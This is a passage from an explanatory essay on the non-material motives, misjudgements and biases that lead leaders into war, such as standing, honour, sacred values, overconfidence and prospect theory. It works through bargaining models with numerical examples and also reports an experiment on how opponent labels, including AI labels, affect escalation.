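Standing played a part in about two-thirds of the wars. It was a motive in 21 of 24 wars in the nineteenth century and 17 of 31 in the twentieth, so it did not disappear with the monarchs who had fought for personal glory. Lebow says he tried to favour rival explanations. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as motivated by security, and he gave security equal weight with standing in the First World War, although he thinks standing mattered more.

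His account of that war describes leaders who valued fighting for its own sake. The Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, and his allies saw the murders in Sarajevo as a challenge from Serbia and wanted war whatever the consequences. The Kaiser thought of the conflict as a duel in which he was Franz Josef's second. In the autumn of 1918 Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff argued for a last battle on German soil to uphold the country's honour. They did not expect to win it, so even an accurate estimate of the chance of victory would not have predicted their proposal.

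Lebow's method is still open to the objection about after-the-fact explanation. He admits that where documents were lacking, he sometimes inferred a state's motives from what it did. He also made the judgements himself, after publishing the theory they support. Eric Moody, who reviewed *Why Nations Fight* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, doubted that anyone could use secondary sources to establish the motives of people who had been dead for centuries. He also questioned the lack of tests for statistical significance. Lebow's defence is that he included every relevant war, not a sample. Some totals in his article are also inconsistent. For example, security accounts for 19 wars in one passage and 18 in another.

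These data pose a further problem for forecasters because they contain only wars. If standing is at stake in two-thirds of all crises, including those that end peacefully, then finding it in two-thirds of wars does not help identify which crises are dangerous. Lebow also concedes that his focus on the states that start wars makes security look less important than it is, since security is a primary concern for the states they attack.

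Lebow (2013), in *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security*, forecast that wars for standing would decline, because starting a successful war no longer raised a country's standing and might lower it. He therefore expected wars involving great or rising powers to become much rarer. Russia, which he classes as a great power, invaded Ukraine nine years later. One war cannot refute a claim about frequency, but this one shows a gap in the reasoning, because even a leader who wants standing above all will act on his own idea of what brings it, which may differ from the view that prevails abroad.

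### Presidents from a culture of honour

Dafoe and his colleague Devin Caughey wanted a measure that no later decision could influence, so they used where American presidents came from. Psychologists and historians have described the American South as a culture of honour, in which people attach unusual importance to a reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to fight if necessary. If Southern presidents brought this attitude to office, they would lose more by conceding than other presidents would. Dafoe's model then predicts that, once a dispute has become militarised, Southern presidents will be more likely to use force, will stay in the dispute longer and will win more often.

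The version of the study in Dafoe's dissertation covers 192 militarised disputes between the United States and a single other country from 1816 to 2001. Of these, 64 began under the eleven presidents with roots in the South and 128 under the others. Disputes under the Southerners lasted almost twice as long, and the United States was nearly twice as likely to use force and nearly three times as likely to win. Dafoe and Caughey (2016) report much the same ratios in *Honor and War*, which covers disputes up to 2010, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*.

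Disputes under the same president are not independent, so the 192 disputes provide much less evidence than 192 independent ones would. The two researchers dealt with this by repeatedly shuffling the label "Southern" at random among the presidents and recalculating the differences each time. Only about 3% of the shuffles supported their three predictions, taken together, as strongly as the real labels did. They also paired each Southern president with a similar president from elsewhere, matching on factors such as American power at the time, recent wars and, in some versions, party. Three of the Southerners took office after the unexpected death of a non-Southern president, so voters are less likely to have chosen them to deal with a dangerous world.

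The main criticism, made in Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy*, is that eleven Southern presidents are too few to support a general rule. Matching cannot fix this, and a few presidents with many disputes strongly influence the averages.

The study is also better evidence for a difference in behaviour than for a difference in motive. As Dafoe acknowledges, Southern presidents might value honour for its own sake, but they might also believe that concessions invite further threats, follow different rules of thumb or face voters who punish weakness. Any of these would make them less willing to concede. Even if the honour explanation is right, it would help to predict only what happens after a dispute begins, because Southern and other presidents entered disputes at the same rate, about 1.6 a year.

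### When a better offer makes things worse

Some motives may not work like ordinary terms in a utility function. If people treat part of what is in dispute as sacred, offering them the compensation that Fearon's proof relies on might offend them and make a settlement less attractive.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They distinguished people who opposed a compromise from "moral absolutists", who ruled it out however great the benefit to their own people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four-fifths of the refugees on the right of return.

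The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to read one of three versions of a peace deal. In the first version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third left out the money, but the Palestinians would give up their own sacred claim, the right of return. Refugees and students read deals with the same structure. In one deal for students, for example, the added money was $1,000 a year to every Palestinian family for ten years.

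The payment or other material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, as a standard model would predict, but increased both among absolutists. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student would report intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and when the Palestinians made one, the odds of intense support for a violent response among absolutist settlers fell by three-quarters. Participants did not think deals with symbolic concessions were more likely to be carried out, so greater confidence in the agreement does not explain the change.

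Ginges and Atran conclude from this research that cost-benefit calculation is an inadequate framework for understanding political violence. That is true of models in which money always makes a deal more attractive, but a thinly rational actor could consistently prefer a deal without a payment to the same deal with one. The important difference from the voting case is that Ginges and colleagues used a separate question to identify the people with this preference, and predicted that a payment would move them in the opposite direction from everyone else. Of the three bodies of evidence, theirs is therefore the clearest answer to the charge that non-material motives can explain anything.

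The study by Ginges and colleagues is weaker evidence about what governments will do. The deals were hypothetical, and participants lost nothing by rejecting them. Some psychologists think that many sacred values are "pseudosacred", meaning that people claim they would never trade them but do so when offered enough. Ginges and colleagues accept that earlier laboratory experiments had pointed that way, which is partly why they studied a real conflict, but they could not make real offers. They also used one-tailed significance tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and are therefore easier to pass.

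The participants were also not the people who would sign a treaty. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe interviews with leaders in the conflict, held to check whether the leaders responded as the public did. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that talks about the right of return could begin once Israel had apologised for 1948. A leader with a sacred value might say this, but so might a negotiator hoping for better terms, so interviews with leaders are less reliable than anonymous surveys of people who have nothing to bargain with.

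### Rare types of leader

Even if most leaders weigh material costs in the ordinary way, a small number who do not can account for much of the danger. A leader's type is the combination of aims and attitude to risk that the leader has and outsiders can only guess. Suppose that 5% of leaders are of a type that attacks in a crisis with probability 0.6, and that the other 95% attack with probability 0.02. Then:

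risk from the rare type = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030

risk from all other leaders = 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

total risk of attack = 0.049, or 4.9%

The rare type accounts for 0.030 of the 0.049 probability of attack, or 61%. An analyst who models the typical leader will therefore describe 19 of 20 leaders correctly but miss most attacks.

The types also matter for how an observer should react to news. Suppose the rare type mobilises troops with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, and that within each type mobilisation reveals nothing more about whether the leader will attack. Out of 1,000 leaders, 45 of the rare type and 95 of the others will mobilise. A leader who has mobilised therefore belongs to the rare type with probability 45/140, or about 32%. The risk of attack is then:

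0.32 × 0.6 + 0.68 × 0.02 = about 0.21

Mobilisation raises the risk of attack from 4.9% to about 21%. If the leader does not mobilise, the risk falls to 2.3%. An analyst who left the rare type out of the model would have put the risk at 2% both before and after mobilisation, because ordinary leaders who mobilise are no more likely to attack than those who do not.

Peace is still the best guess after mobilisation, and it will be right about four times in five. The 21% figure depends heavily on how common the rare type is. If it makes up 1% of leaders instead of 5%, mobilisation raises the risk only to about 7%, and if it makes up 10%, to 31%. Nobody has a reliable count of such leaders, and the way leaders come to power may make the type more or less common among them than among people in general.

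### How a small chance of toughness changes everyone else

The calculation assumes that ordinary leaders behave the same way whether or not the rare type exists. In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed why this assumption might be wrong. They modeled a firm that threatens new competitors with a price war, but the same reasoning applies to a leader who faces a series of challengers.

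Each challenger sees what happened to the earlier ones. It gains 0.5 if it challenges and the leader gives in, loses 0.5 if the leader fights, and gets nothing if it stays away, so it will stay away if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. A tough leader always fights. An ordinary leader would rather give in than fight, but would like future challengers to stay away.

If everyone knows that the leader is ordinary, every challenger attacks. The leader will give in to the last challenger because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-to-last challenger would therefore deter nobody, so the leader gives in then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger. The game theorist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox because it seems odd that a firm with branches in twenty towns would never fight one competitor to frighten off the rest.

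Now suppose the challengers think there is a small chance that the leader is tough. The last challenger will stay away only if it puts that chance above 50%. This gives an ordinary leader a reason to fight the second-to-last challenger, since giving in would reveal that the leader is not tough. In equilibrium, an ordinary leader fights just often enough for a fight to raise the last challenger's estimate to 50%. The total probability of a fight is then twice the chance that the leader is tough. If the second-to-last challenger puts that chance above 25%, it will stay away because a fight is more likely than not.

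The threshold halves with each additional challenger left, from 12.5% with three to 6.25% with four and about 3.1% with five. If the chance of toughness is 5% and there are twenty challengers, the first sixteen stay away, even though there is a 95% chance that the leader is ordinary. If one of the first fifteen did attack, even an ordinary leader would fight. These results hold as long as the leader's gain from a period without a challenge is greater than the loss from a fight.

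Observers learn very little about a leader's type in the early rounds, because both types would do the same thing. The difference appears near the end, when ordinary leaders have fewer future rounds to protect. A forecaster who has watched a leader stand firm for ten years may therefore be seeing the effect of a strong incentive rather than an unusual character.

Dafoe tested a related idea by comparing leaders' early years in office with their later ones. New leaders have a less settled reputation and more time to benefit from one. He found that their early disputes differed from their later ones in the ways his model predicted, by relatively large amounts. Comparing leaders with themselves removes many differences of personality and country, but leaders also age and gain experience over the same years.

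Political scientists disagree about whether a reputation for resolve is worth fighting for. Daryl Press has argued that governments judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and pay little attention to its record. If he is right, many leaders have fought for a reputation that did little to help them. But a leader's belief in the value of a reputation matters more for predicting what the leader will do than its real value.

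### Pretending to be mad

An ordinary leader might gain a reputation for not caring about losses by acting irrationally. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that simulating madness could be very wise. Economists who studied nuclear strategy early in the Cold War developed the modern version, known as the madman theory, which Richard Nixon later adopted (CEIBS, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, talk abstract). A threat to start a ruinous war is hard to believe from a leader who would suffer in it, but easier to believe if the leader does not seem to care.

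The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested whether a reputation for madness helps leaders. She coded slight reputations, such as George W. Bush's, separately from strong ones, such as Kim Jong-il's and Gaddafi's. Her article *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) reports that perceived madness harms general deterrence, a state's ability to discourage challenges before they arise. In crisis bargaining, it is sometimes harmful but may help under certain conditions.

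McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem. An opponent who believes a mad leader's threats may also doubt the leader's promises of peace, and according to the talk abstract this doubt is greatest when the reputation is very strong. In the bargaining example, a little doubt is enough to make B fight. If A demands 0.65, B keeps 0.35 by conceding and expects 0.3 from war. If B would be left with only 0.1 should A attack after the concession, B will prefer to fight at once when it puts the chance of such an attack above 20%.

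These tests have limits. McManus corrected *Crazy Like a Fox?* because she had miscoded a variable used in all her main regressions, though she reported that most of the resulting changes did not affect her substantive conclusions. People are also likely to call a leader mad after he has started reckless fights, so it is hard to separate the effect of a reputation for madness from the effect of whatever produced it. Writing about Donald Trump's first term, McManus (2017) declined to make a definite prediction, but she thought leaders did not often gain much from seeming mad.

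Feigning also makes genuine cases harder to detect. In the earlier example, 5% of leaders attack with probability 0.6. If ordinary leaders try to pass for them by mobilising troops with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, then out of 1,000 leaders, 45 of the rare type still mobilise, but so do 475 others. The chance that a leader who mobilises belongs to the rare type drops from 32% to about 9%, and the risk of attack after mobilisation drops from 21% to 7%. An observer who does not know about the pretence will overestimate that risk threefold. Even an observer who knows about it will put the risk at 7% for every leader who mobilises, and so underestimate the danger from the few who attack with probability 0.6.

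## Misjudgement and attitudes to risk

A leader with ordinary aims can escalate even when another option has higher expected utility. The leader may misjudge the opponent or the odds, or may judge both correctly and still choose the worse option. Either error violates the rational-actor model, but a forecaster can use it to improve predictions if the leader keeps erring in the same direction.

### Misreading the opponent

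In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described the most common mistakes leaders make. They fit new information into what they already believe, so evidence that should change their minds often strengthens their views. They overestimate how united and calculating other governments are, and mistake accidents for parts of a plan. They also assume that everyone can see their intentions are peaceful, so when a rival arms out of fear of them, they conclude that it is hostile.

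Misperception can make war more or less likely. In the earlier bargaining case, A has a 60% chance of winning, war costs A 0.1, and A knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 0.4. Suppose B judges the odds correctly, but A's leader misjudges them and assumes that B agrees. Repeating the calculation with A's mistaken estimate gives these results:

| A's estimate of its chance of winning | A's demand | Risk of war A expects | Actual risk of war |
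|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 60% (correct) | 0.75 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The leader in the bottom row has misplaced certainty, a false belief that outcomes are more predictable and risks smaller than the available evidence shows. An observer who knew that this leader overestimated A's chances by ten points would forecast war, while the leader still expected peace. But an observer who knew only that the leader was off by ten points, and thought overestimation and underestimation equally likely, would average the two forecasts, 12.5% and 62.5%, and get 37.5%, the same forecast as for a leader who makes no mistakes. Knowing that a leader misjudges the odds therefore helps a forecaster only if the forecaster also knows the direction of the error.

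### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is probably the mistake most likely to bias decisions in a known direction. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that states are no more rational than people, who tend to exaggerate their own virtue, their control over events and their prospects. Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine in 2022 fits this pattern, and a commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, compares it with Russia's misjudgement of Japan in 1904.

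In a 2006 computer wargame run by Johnson and colleagues, volunteers led rival countries after predicting how well they would do compared with the other players. On average, they expected to do better than the group as a whole could, and those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone was related to expectations across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the researchers could not distinguish its influence from other differences between the sexes. In a 2012 experiment by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, people chose policies in hypothetical international crises, and those who were more confident that their policy would succeed tended to choose more aggressive ones.

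Neither experiment shows that confidence caused the aggression. A person who already wants to attack may become confident in order to justify attacking. The volunteers also had little to lose and had not been selected for their judgement.

Competition between states need not favour leaders with accurate beliefs, although the argument that Waltz borrowed from Friedman implies that it would eliminate overconfident ones. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated a population of states that fought over territory. Overconfident states came to predominate over accurate and underconfident ones. They attacked more often and gained resources from their successes, while more cautious states passed up wars they would probably have won. This result depends on the rules of the simulation.

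*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) contains the largest set of judgements by real officials. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four staff colleges in Europe and North America. Each participant estimated the chance that each of thirty to forty statements was true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts.

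When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. The first error was larger (33 points against 22), so they were especially prone to believe things that were false. Friedman also scored each official by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge.

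In the example of the leader who wants to seize a province, attacking pays only if the chance of victory is above 60%. A leader who felt 90% sure of winning would expect a gain of 30 and attack. If leaders this confident were right only 57% of the time, the true expected value would be −3. An outsider who estimated the odds accurately and assumed that the leader did the same would wrongly predict peace.

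This calculation assumes that a leader about to start a war is as badly calibrated as officers answering a questionnaire. Friedman describes his results as a measure of intuition, but officials put more effort into real decisions. Calibration also depends on the difficulty of the questions. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) describes the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident about hard problems and underconfident about easy ones. This may help explain why David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whose work Friedman discusses, found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts.

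Overconfidence is also easy to reduce, at least briefly. Friedman gave some officials an account of how earlier participants had erred, and the officials became significantly less overconfident after spending about two minutes reading it. Other biases may be harder to reduce. According to Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon described an experiment in which people learned about the tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to their character instead of their circumstances, and then showed that tendency more strongly. Renshon did not think cognitive biases were the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

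### Gains, losses and the choice to gamble

A leader may know the odds and still gamble. Expected-utility theory allows for risk acceptance, which means preferring a gamble to a sure outcome of the same expected value, but treats it as a stable taste. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed an alternative, prospect theory, in which the same person is often cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses. People judge gains and losses as changes from a reference point, which is whatever they regard as normal or due. Kahneman and Tversky published a more precise version of the theory in 1992.

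The theory replaces utility with a value function. For a gain or loss of size *x*:

value of a gain = *x*^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent makes each additional unit matter less than the one before, so losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50. The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain, which Kahneman and Tversky called loss aversion.

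The theory also replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*)

Here *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.11, and a 90% chance gets about 0.77.

Suppose a leader must either accept a settlement that costs 45 or fight, with an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. Fighting loses 50 on average, so a leader who minimised the average loss would settle. Under prospect theory, the calculation is:

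value of settling = −2.25 × 45^0.88 = about −64

weight of a 50% chance of loss = about 0.454

value of fighting = 0.454 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = about −59

The leader fights because the gamble offers a chance of avoiding any loss. The leader would accept a settlement only if it meant losing less than about 41.

This preference can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose two states each regard a province worth 100 as entirely their own, have an even chance of winning a war over it, and would lose 5 each by fighting. If both maximised their expected holdings, each would accept anything above 45, so an even split would satisfy them. But because each regards the whole province as its own, it sees an even split as a loss of 50, with a value of about −70. War means losing either 5 or 105, which has a value of about −66, so both prefer war. Each would need at least 53 to settle, which is impossible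 with only 100 to divide. Fearon's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that neither leader likes gambling.

Prospect theory predicts that leaders facing losses will be cautious when escalation carries a small chance of catastrophe, and reckless when the chance of a heavy loss is moderate or high. The popular summary, that leaders facing losses take risks, omits the first case. Suppose a leader must choose between losing 45 for certain and a 5% chance of losing 900. The average loss is the same, but the leader gives the small probability more than twice its proper weight. The leader therefore values the gamble at about −100 and the sure loss at −64, and accepts the sure loss.

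### Finding the reference point

The prediction depends on what the leader regards as normal. In the first choice, settling meant losing 45, and fighting meant an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. If the leader has already written off the whole 100, settling looks like a gain of 55 and fighting like an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing. Settling then has a value of about 34 and fighting only about 24, so the leader settles, even though the odds and material outcomes are the same as before.

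With the 1992 numbers, the prediction changes well before the leader writes off the whole 100. A leader who has accepted a loss of about 12 is indifferent between settling and fighting, and one who has accepted a slightly larger loss settles. A forecaster would have to locate the reference point, which exists only in the leader's mind, to within an eighth of what is at stake. If the forecaster chooses the reference point after the decision, the theory can explain either war or peace, just as an added taste for honour can.

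Analysts usually assume that people compare outcomes with what they already have. This works badly for leaders who believe they are entitled to more. Analysts can instead look for a leader's aspirations in speeches, plans and private papers from before the crisis. Rose McDermott used historical evidence in this way in her study of President Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in April 1980. She argued that Carter compared his situation with the one before the hostages were taken, saw himself as already losing, and so accepted a risky mission. But an analyst who reads the papers after the mission already knows which comparison would fit the theory, and may interpret them to match.

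Jack Levy suggested a rule that analysts can apply before a dispute escalates. People adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses, so after one state takes land from another, the new owner soon regards it as its own while the old owner still considers it stolen. Each side then sees any compromise as a loss. Analysts using this rule would look for recent transfers of territory, although the rule doesn't specify how long the adjustment takes. Researchers could test it on disputes that ended peacefully as well as on wars.

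Some leaders may have no fixed reference point. Davis asks whether any concession could have prevented war with Hitler, and considers whether Hitler's ambitions changed with the responses he met. If so, even his private papers from 1936 would have been a poor guide to what he would regard as a loss in 1938. Davis also warns against patching a rational-choice model with psychological findings whenever a prediction fails, because each patch makes the model less coherent.

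The 1992 numbers are medians from the choices of 25 graduate students, who considered hypothetical sums of money. Slightly different numbers would change the leader's choice in the first example. If the exponent for losses were 1 instead of 0.88, with the same decision weights, settling would be better by a tiny margin. Many experiments support the shape of the functions, but a forecast about one leader depends on that leader's own numbers.

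### Whether the biases reach people in power

Most laboratory evidence comes from students or members of the public. Leaders have more experience, more at stake and more staff, and they were selected from many people who wanted their jobs. This selection could favour better judgement, but it could also favour people who enjoy risk and rarely doubt themselves.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Overall, the politicians were at least as prone to the errors tested as the citizens were. One task tested the effect of sunk costs, which are money, effort or lives that have been spent and cannot be recovered. Participants voted on whether to extend a small loan programme, and received different information about what had already gone into it. A rational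 decision-maker would consider only future costs and benefits, but the politicians were more inclined than the citizens to continue because of past spending. They also stuck more closely to policies labelled as the status quo, and different wordings of the same risks strongly affected their choices.

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon, 2015) reports an experiment on sunk costs with political and military leaders. Fear of losing status made participants more likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, but a sense of power reduced the effect. A leader whose war is going badly has both sunk costs and a reputation to protect, and the results suggest that an insecure leader may find it harder to stop than a secure one. However, the participants were not risking lives or their jobs. A leader who continues a bad war to avoid being overthrown may also be calculating correctly.

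Joshua Kertzer compiled experiments that had been run on both the public and elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how much each experimental change, such as different wording or extra information, affected the two groups. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of 162 comparisons, but in only 19 (12%) after he corrected for the false positives that many tests produce. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), Kertzer attributed many differences in political attitudes to the make-up of elite groups rather than their expertise.

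Finding no difference between elites and the public is weak evidence that they are alike if neither group responded to the experiment. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, removed comparisons that were not about politics or did not test a real change, and combined similar ones. Of the 90 that remained, 21 (23%) showed a significant difference after the correction. But only 28 of the changes tested had a significant effect on the public, and 30 on elites. The two groups differed significantly in 19 of those 30 cases. This probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting cases in which elites responded strongly also selects cases in which chance made their response look large.

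The same counts suggest that elites resemble the public more closely in well-established psychological biases than in their other responses, though this is a rough comparison of small samples. Before the correction, 32 of the 90 comparisons showed a significant difference. When Guntermann and Lenz left out the experiments on those biases, 27 of the remaining 66 did. The excluded experiments therefore produced 5 differences in 24 comparisons, or 21%, against 41% for the rest.

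The evidence gives forecasters no reason to assume that holding high office stops people from reasoning from sunk costs or being swayed by wording. But none of these experiments tested heads of government, and their results are averages. Politicians on average continue failing projects too long, but a particular leader may not.

### How a label changes escalation

A leader's belief about what kind of opponent they face may change their behaviour even if the opponent and the stakes stay the same. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, tested this in a live auction with 1,395 people in Britain. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points by raising a shared price in steps of 5. Both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won.

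Under these rules, a player who has bid 95 for a prize of 100, against an opponent's bid of 100, can concede and lose 95, or bid 105 and lose only 5 if the opponent then stops. The opponent then faces the same choice, so the price can rise well past 100. Each pair played thirty rounds, and in 14% of pairs the average final price was higher than the prize.

Participants faced another person, an AI agent trained to imitate people, or an AI agent trained to favour bids that had earned more. They read that they would face one particular kind of opponent, that two kinds were equally likely, or only that they would face "an opponent". Every description was true, and most kinds of opponent appeared under several descriptions, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the actual opponent.

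Participants who read nothing specific about their opponent and faced a person reached a median price of about 56. With the real opponent held constant, reading that the opponent was or might be human raised the median by 6.7 points. Reading that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the median by 8.8 points. The labels "an AI" and "AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect. People therefore escalated less when they thought the machine might be optimising, rather than against machines in general.

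In an unplanned analysis, the labels mainly affected how often participants raised their bids while already ahead. They made little difference to how often participants responded when behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a human opponent may make people want to compete, while pushing an optimal player may seem futile, but they could not test either explanation. Belief in the label does not fully explain the result, since 61% of those told they were certainly facing a human later guessed that they had faced an AI. But they made this guess only after thirty rounds and may have believed the label at first.

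The experiment suggests that an analyst modelling escalation has to know how each side sees the other, as well as what each stands to gain. It offers little guidance on how large the effect would be in politics, because participants could not lose money (a negative balance only meant no bonus) and had no advisers, no past relationship with the opponent and no way to negotiate. The researchers assigned labels by session, so other differences between sessions might explain part of the result.

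### A model in which players make mistakes

Economists have a general method for allowing errors without listing every bias. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but not always, and take each other's mistakes into account. The game and the payoffs stay the same. What changes is the rule for choosing. In the most common version, if conceding is better for B than fighting by an amount *d*, then:

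probability that B fights = 1 / (1 + e^(*kd*))

The number *k* measures the precision of B's choices. If *k* is zero, B is equally likely to choose either option. As *k* grows, the probability that B chooses the better option rises towards 1. B makes a mistake less often when it would lose more by it. If *k* is 20, B wrongly fights 27% of the time when conceding is better by 0.05, and 12% of the time when conceding is better by 0.1.

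In the first bargaining example, everyone knows that A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. If both were perfectly rational, A would demand just under 0.7 and B would accept. Now suppose that B makes errors, with *k* at 20, but A does not. (In a full quantal response equilibrium, A would make errors too.) A's best demand falls to about 0.66, and B still fights 31% of the time. If *k* is 100, A demands about 0.67 and the risk of war is 6%. War can therefore happen without secrets, shifts in power or unusual motives, and if A expects B to err, it will demand less than the standard model predicts.

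This fits a common finding that people in laboratory contests fight harder than standard theory predicts. *Political games of attack and defence* describes experiments in which each player has 10 units to spend on attacking or defending. In theory nobody should ever spend more than 6, but players often do. Ordinary equilibrium gives such choices a probability of zero, so a single one contradicts it. A model that allows for errors gives every action a positive probability, including a small one for these choices, so researchers can score its forecasts and compare them with those of other models.

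Curtis Signorino brought quantal response equilibrium to the study of war in 1999. He showed that standard statistical models of conflict can give misleading results when they ignore that each state's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A model of deterrence, for example, has to include the attacker's estimate of whether the defender will resist. Researchers can use quantal response equilibrium to estimate both sides' decisions together from many past crises.

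Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in a single game if the modeller places no restrictions on the distribution of errors. The theory makes testable predictions only when the modeller fixes the form of the errors, and preferably also requires *k* to stay the same across several games. Even then, an apparent error may be a rational response to something the modeller cannot see, because the same equation describes a B that sometimes makes mistakes and one that sometimes has a private reason to fight. *Political games of attack and defence* gives the players' concern for each other's welfare, or their wish to win, as one explanation for the excessive spending.

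Quantal response equilibrium helps most with repeated decisions, where researchers can estimate *k* from earlier choices. A leader may face only one or two crises in a career, and a value of *k* estimated from students playing thirty rounds for small sums may not apply. The standard version also assumes that players see the payoffs correctly and make only random errors. An overconfident leader misjudges the payoffs, and will make the same mistake however precisely they choose.

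## What changes when one person or a small group decides

A leader's errors and private ambitions matter most when nobody can overrule the leader. Decision-making is centralised when one person or a very small group can make a major decision that nobody else can block. An autocrat who commands the army has this power, and a founder who controls a company's board may have it too. Blattman argues that such power strengthens all five of his reasons for war, but some of its effects make leaders' choices more variable without making them more aggressive on average.

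### Leaders who escape the costs

In the first bargaining example, A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, so B would concede up to 0.7 to avoid fighting. War is worth only 0.5 to A as a nation. But suppose that A's leader bears a fifth of the national cost, or 0.02, and gets a private gain of 0.15 from fighting, perhaps a firmer hold on office. Then:

value of war to A's leader = 0.6 − 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.73

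This is more than B would concede, so no bargain exists.

Escaping the costs would not have been enough to cause this war. Without the private gain, war would be worth 0.58 to the leader, and B could still offer anything between 0.58 and 0.7. Even a leader who bore none of the costs would accept 0.6. The bargaining range disappears only when the private gain exceeds the leader's share of A's costs plus all of B's costs, here 0.12. Escaping the costs is more dangerous when B has private information, because it leads A's leader to make riskier demands.

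Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, use the term "political bias" for the gap between a leader's incentives and those of the country. They define it as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would collect 3% of the spoils and owns 1% of the national wealth has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased, and weighs gains against losses as the country as a whole would. The gains can include power or personal recognition as well as money.

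In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys 10 in each country, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. On average, each country gains 20 and loses 30. A leader wants to attack if the bias is above 1.5, because 20 times the bias is then more than 30.

The other country can try to buy peace. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders take the same share of such a payment as they would of the spoils, so a biased leader also finds the payment unusually attractive. The smallest payment that will stop the attack is:

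payment = 20 − 30 / bias

The payment needed to prevent an attack is 5 for a leader with a bias of 2, 10 for a bias of 3 and 12.5 for a bias of 4. War would cost the other country 10 on average, so an unbiased leader there will pay at most 10. A payment can therefore prevent war unless the aggressor's bias is above 3. If both leaders have a bias above 1.5, both want to attack and no payment helps.

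Two unbiased leaders, by contrast, can always find a payment that prevents war, provided the recipient can commit to peace. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this explains why democracies rarely fight each other, on the assumption that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. That assumption does not always hold. A president who expects a war to help with re-election has a bias above 1, and one who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1. Voters may even want a biased leader, because a hawkish negotiator can extract payments from other countries. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 receives 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting. If the spoils of war later prove larger than the voters expected, the same leader will start a war that the voters did not want.

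### Paying the leader to keep the peace

A side payment could also restore peace in the first example, where A's leader wants 0.73 and B will give up only 0.7. Suppose the leader values money in a private account five times as much as territory of equal value to the country. B can then concede 0.67 in territory and pay the leader 0.02. B gives up 0.69 in total, but the leader values the deal at 0.77 and accepts. A's citizens could also pay the leader. They expect 0.5 from war and could get 0.7 from a settlement, a gain of 0.2, while the leader needs only an extra 0.03.

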